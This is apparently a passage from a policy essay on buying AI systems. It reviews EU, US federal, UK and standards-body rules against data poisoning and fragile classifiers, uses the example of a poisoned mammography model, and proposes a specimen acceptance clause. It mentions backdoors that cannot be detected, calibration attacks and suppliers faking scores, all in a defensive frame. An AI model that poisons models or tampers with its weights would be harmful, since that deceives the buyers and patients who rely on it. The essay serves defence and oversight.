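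Two definitions in the high-risk version leave the buyer exposed. "Delivery" happens when the supplier informs the buyer that the system meets all agreed conditions, so it depends on the supplier's own statement. A "Substantial Modification" is a change that affects compliance or the intended use and that the supplier did not plan for in its original conformity assessment. Retraining planned from the start therefore triggers no extra audit, even though planned retraining on poisoned data can ruin a model's calibration as easily as unplanned retraining can.

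### US federal purchasing rules

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets purchasing policy for federal agencies. Its *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) applies to contracts that agencies have put out to tender since the end of September 2025. It excludes national security systems and common commercial products that include some AI, such as word processors.

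Agencies must test suppliers' proposed systems as far as practicable. For independent evaluations under the contract, they must use data they define themselves. The supplier should not have access to these data, and they should be as similar as possible to the data the system handles in use. Suppliers must provide the access and time needed for these evaluations. An agency may instead let the supplier run the tests, but it must monitor them closely and require enough detail to reproduce the results where practicable.

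This is strong official support for a reference set that the supplier has never seen. But a test set that closely resembles ordinary use can't distinguish two models that differ only on unusual inputs, like the two screening models that agreed on every available image. An agency could follow the memorandum fully and still miss a fragile model. The same data would be very good for measuring calibration, which OMB does not mention. OMB does mention explainability, meaning an agency's ability to give evidence or reasons for an output, and treats clear documentation as the main way to achieve it.

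The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, has a newer clause for language models that took effect on 19 October 2026. According to the law firm Wiley's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the clause applies when a language model is a material feature of the product and handles government data, so it would not cover an image classifier.

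Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the government can run automated assessments for bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors of its choice, and can suspend use of the model at any time. Contractors have seven days to report a material change that degrades performance or truthfulness. The clause also requires an acknowledgement of uncertainty "where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". This is the closest any of these rules comes to calibration, but it is still not very close, because a chatbot could acknowledge uncertainty by adding "I may be wrong" to every answer, which wouldn't help users tell which answers to doubt.

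### Voluntary guidance and standards

NIST's 2025 taxonomy explains attacks and possible defences in detail, but does not require anyone to act on it. NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework is also voluntary. The framework treats robustness and explainability as parts of trustworthy AI and lists data poisoning as a common security concern. It recommends that independent assessors, or staff who did not develop the system, take part in regular assessments. Each organisation decides how much risk to tolerate.

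The British government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) covers data poisoning and calls for testing by the developer before release and by the organisation that operates the system before it goes into use. The government's older *Guidelines for AI procurement* (2020) encourage public buyers to make explainability a design criterion, but neither document sets a pass mark.

International standards cited in a sales brochure are easy to misread. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that an auditor has examined how a company manages its AI work, but not that anyone has attacked the model. ISO/IEC 24029-2 is much more relevant to robustness because it describes how to assess neural networks with formal methods, which produce mathematical proofs, though the user still has to choose the limits. IEEE 3119, published in 2025, describes a process for buying AI, from defining the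 problem to monitoring the contract.

| Rule or guidance | Relevant topics it names | Metric or threshold | Who tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 15, EU AI Act | Robustness, poisoning | Supplier declares its accuracy metrics; no pass mark | Supplier, with an outside body for some products |
| EU model clauses, high-risk | Robustness, poisoning, explanations | Left for the parties to fill in | Supplier before delivery; buyer may audit |
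| OMB purchasing memorandum | Explanations | Agency chooses | Agency, or supplier under close monitoring |
| GSA clause | Acknowledging uncertainty | None for calibration | Government may run its own assessments |
| NIST taxonomy | Robustness, poisoning | None | Not a testing rule |
| NIST risk framework | Robustness, explanations, poisoning | Each organisation sets its own | Developer or user, with independent assessors |
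| UK code and guidelines | Poisoning in the code; explanations in the guidelines | None | Developer, then operator |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Robustness | Methods, but no pass mark | Whoever applies the standard |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Management of AI work | No pass mark for a model | Auditor examines the organisation |
| IEEE 3119 | The purchasing process | No technical pass mark | Buyer evaluates suppliers and products |

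### A poisoned mammography model in a federal hospital

The medical device sector has some of the strictest acceptance practices. Suppose a hospital run by the Indian Health Service, a US federal agency, wants to buy a mammography classifier. Someone has poisoned the classifier's training images, which made it fragile but lowered its accuracy by only one percentage point.

The supplier first needs authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA's rules for software that helps to detect and diagnose cancer on radiology images require performance tests of the software alone and of doctors using it. Typical measures are sensitivity, specificity and the area under the ROC curve. These are calculated on unaltered images, so the poisoned model scores well. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA listed data poisoning among the threats that suppliers should consider. A supplier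 unaware of the poisoning could describe good security measures and still submit this model.

The hospital then buys the model. A companion memorandum from OMB presumes that AI is high-impact if it affects diagnosis or a device's medical functions, according to Mondaq's *White House memorandum elaborates on prior executive order*, so the hospital has to test the model before using it. If it can't get the code, the model or the data, it has to test some other way, such as sending inputs to the supplier's service and studying the outputs. It would probably run the model on past mammograms with known outcomes. This would test clean accuracy again, on better data, and the poisoned model would still pass.

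The hospital could calculate calibration from the same outputs if they included scores, but nothing requires it to. It would also run noise and attack tests only if someone there thought of them. If the software marks suspicious regions, comparing the marks with known cancers would expose badly misplaced marks, but would not show whether the score depended on the marked region. If the hospital starts with a small, short pilot that its agency's chief AI officer has certified, even the required testing applies only where practicable.

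By contrast, a medical physicist has to evaluate a hospital's new mammography machine before it goes into service, and US rules limit the average radiation dose to 3 milligrays per exposure of a standard test object. The same rules set no numerical limits for software that reads the images.

Updates can get even less scrutiny. The FDA can authorise a plan for future changes, and the supplier can then make those changes without a new submission. OMB encourages but does not require agencies to demand that a new version meet performance standards before it is used, or that the supplier go back to the old version if it fails. An agency could also choose accuracy as its only standard.

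### Who should do the testing?

Only the buyer can test a model on data from its own scanners and patients that the supplier has never seen. This matters most when the supplier is dishonest, because the supplier's own results then can't be trusted. However, Sanchez-Graells argues that very few public buyers have the skills to write detailed technical requirements, and that the rest will copy existing standards or negotiate with suppliers who know far more, which makes the buyer a "rule-taker". This argument seems right for attack tests, where poorly chosen settings can make a fragile model look safe. It is less convincing for calibration, which a competent analyst can measure in half a day.

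Others would have suppliers certify their own models. A supplier already has the weights, gradients and training data that the strongest tests need, and one set of tests can serve many customers. Large fines for false certificates would also give suppliers good reason to test properly. But a supplier that has tampered with its own model can hardly be trusted to certify it. A certificate's value also depends on the standard behind it, and the only harmonised standard so far concerns quality management. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho calls for more openness about how the remaining standards are written.

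Sanchez-Graells proposes that an independent authority approve AI purchases and certify the standards they rely on. This would remove the conflict of interest and spare small buyers a lot of work. But a national authority would not have each hospital's images, and suppliers could learn to pass its tests if it reused the same data for years.

A different view is that buyers should control who can alter a model's data and weights, because testing the finished model comes too late. The strongest support is a cryptographic proof by Goldwasser and colleagues that some backdoors are undetectable by any efficient test. Good records also help an honest supplier trace an attack by an outsider. But perfect control of the data would not have made Le and Cao's digit networks equally robust, because those networks differed only in their random seeds. It also would not stop a supplier from training a model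 honestly and then tampering with its weights.

Contracts may also not bind the company where the poisoning happened. Will reports that GSA's final clause passes duties down only to subcontractors that handle government data. Nvidia's Bruce Andrews had argued for this approach in a comment on the draft: "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." That makes sense for protecting government data, but a company that trained the underlying model years earlier may never handle any, even though the poison would have entered during its training run.

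The choice therefore depends on whom the buyer has reason to distrust. Supply-chain controls are most useful against outsiders, and certification works if the supplier is honest and the standard is good. Only tests run by the buyer, or by someone the buyer trusts, do not depend on the supplier's honesty. A sensible compromise is for the supplier to run the expensive attack tests and hand over the software and settings, while the buyer repeats a random sample of those tests and makes its own measurements of calibration and noise.

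### A specimen acceptance clause

Friedler (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, uses the term "intermediate instruments" for the tools that turn broad principles into working procedures. An acceptance clause is one such instrument. The sample clause below is for an image classifier with two labels that are about equally common. The classifier's confidence scores determine which cases a second person reviews. A buyer would replace the example numbers after looking at reference models and the intended use.

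1. Acceptance. The Buyer accepts the Model in writing after it passes the tests in this clause. Delivery, payment and pilot use are not acceptance.
2. Properties and metrics. On the Reference Set, the Model must:
   - label at least 90% of unaltered images in each class correctly;
   - have average confidence within 3 percentage points of its accuracy overall, and within 5 points in each Group;
   - label at least 75% of images correctly with noise matched to the Buyer's equipment, and at least 60% under an attack that changes each pixel by at most 1/255;
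   - lose at least twice as much confidence when the Buyer blanks out the 10% of pixels that the explanation ranks highest as when the Buyer blanks out a random 10%.

The Model fails a test if it misses the limit by more than the 95% margin of error. (3) The Buyer lists the Groups, each with at least 70 cases, in an annex that a third party keeps sealed until testing ends. (4) The Buyer collects and labels the Reference Set, and uses new images for any repeat test. The Supplier must not see the Reference Set or train on it. (5) The Supplier provides a copy of the Model that runs on the Buyer's machines, with unrounded scores, gradients and every processing step between the raw image and the label. (6) The Supplier gives 30 days' notice of any change to the weights, processing steps or scores. The accepted version stays in use until the new one passes the same tests. (7) If the Model fails,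 the Supplier may submit one corrected version. If that fails too, the Buyer may reject it and recover the price. If an accepted Model later falls below a limit, the Buyer may suspend it or return to an earlier accepted version. The Buyer does not have to prove why the Model failed. The Supplier keeps its training records and opens them to an independent auditor after any failure.

**Acceptance.** The first term prevents the supplier from completing the sale by declaring the system ready, as the EU clauses' definition of delivery would allow. It also stops a pilot from becoming permanent by default.

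The accuracy limit applies to each class because a good average can hide poor accuracy on one class. The confidence limit would catch the strong temperature attack by Lee and colleagues. Overconfidence on some inputs can still cancel out underconfidence on others, so a buyer with enough data could add a limit on expected calibration error (ECE).

The noise and attack limits fall between the scores of the sound and poisoned VGG16 models that He and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10. For larger images, the buyer may need a smaller perturbation so that sound and poisoned models don't both score near zero. The last limit applies to a deletion test, but a lender would do better to test counterfactuals.

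Allowing for the margin of error favors the supplier. With 70 cases and 90% accuracy, the margin is about 7 points, so a model would fail the 5-point limit for a group only if the measured gap exceeded about 12 points. That would catch the 34-point gap that Rabanser and colleagues' target implied for loan applicants, but not a milder attack. If the supplier instead had to prove that the gap was below 5 points, every model would fail on so few cases. A buyer who needs more certainty about a group has to collect more cases from it.

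A sealed list of the groups the buyer will test makes it harder for a supplier to provide a model that behaves well only for those groups. It also stops the buyer from choosing the groups after seeing the results.

The mix of cases in the reference set matters, as does keeping the set secret. Cancer is rare in breast screening, so a buyer needs extra cancer images to measure accuracy on those cases. For the calibration test, the buyer must then weight the results back to the true mix, or even a well-calibrated model could appear to underestimate the risk of cancer.

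If the buyer runs the model locally, the supplier can't make up scores on its own server. If the supplier refuses to hand over the weights, the contract could allow a zero-knowledge proof for the calibration test, but the buyer wouldn't have the gradients that let attack tests run with little computation.

The wording on updates covers "any change" because the EU clauses would not trigger an audit for retraining that the supplier had planned. The notice has to come before the change because, under the GSA clause, the government could learn of a worse model up to seven days after people had started using it.

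**Remedy.** The buyer can reject a fragile model without accusing anyone of poisoning it, and the limit of one resubmission makes it harder for a model to pass by luck. The buyer could also borrow the audit term in the European Commission's clauses, under which the supplier normally receives a reasonable fee for its costs but gets nothing if the audit finds that it broke its obligations. The training records can help establish why a model failed. The contract should also treat a hidden trigger discovered after acceptance as a failure.
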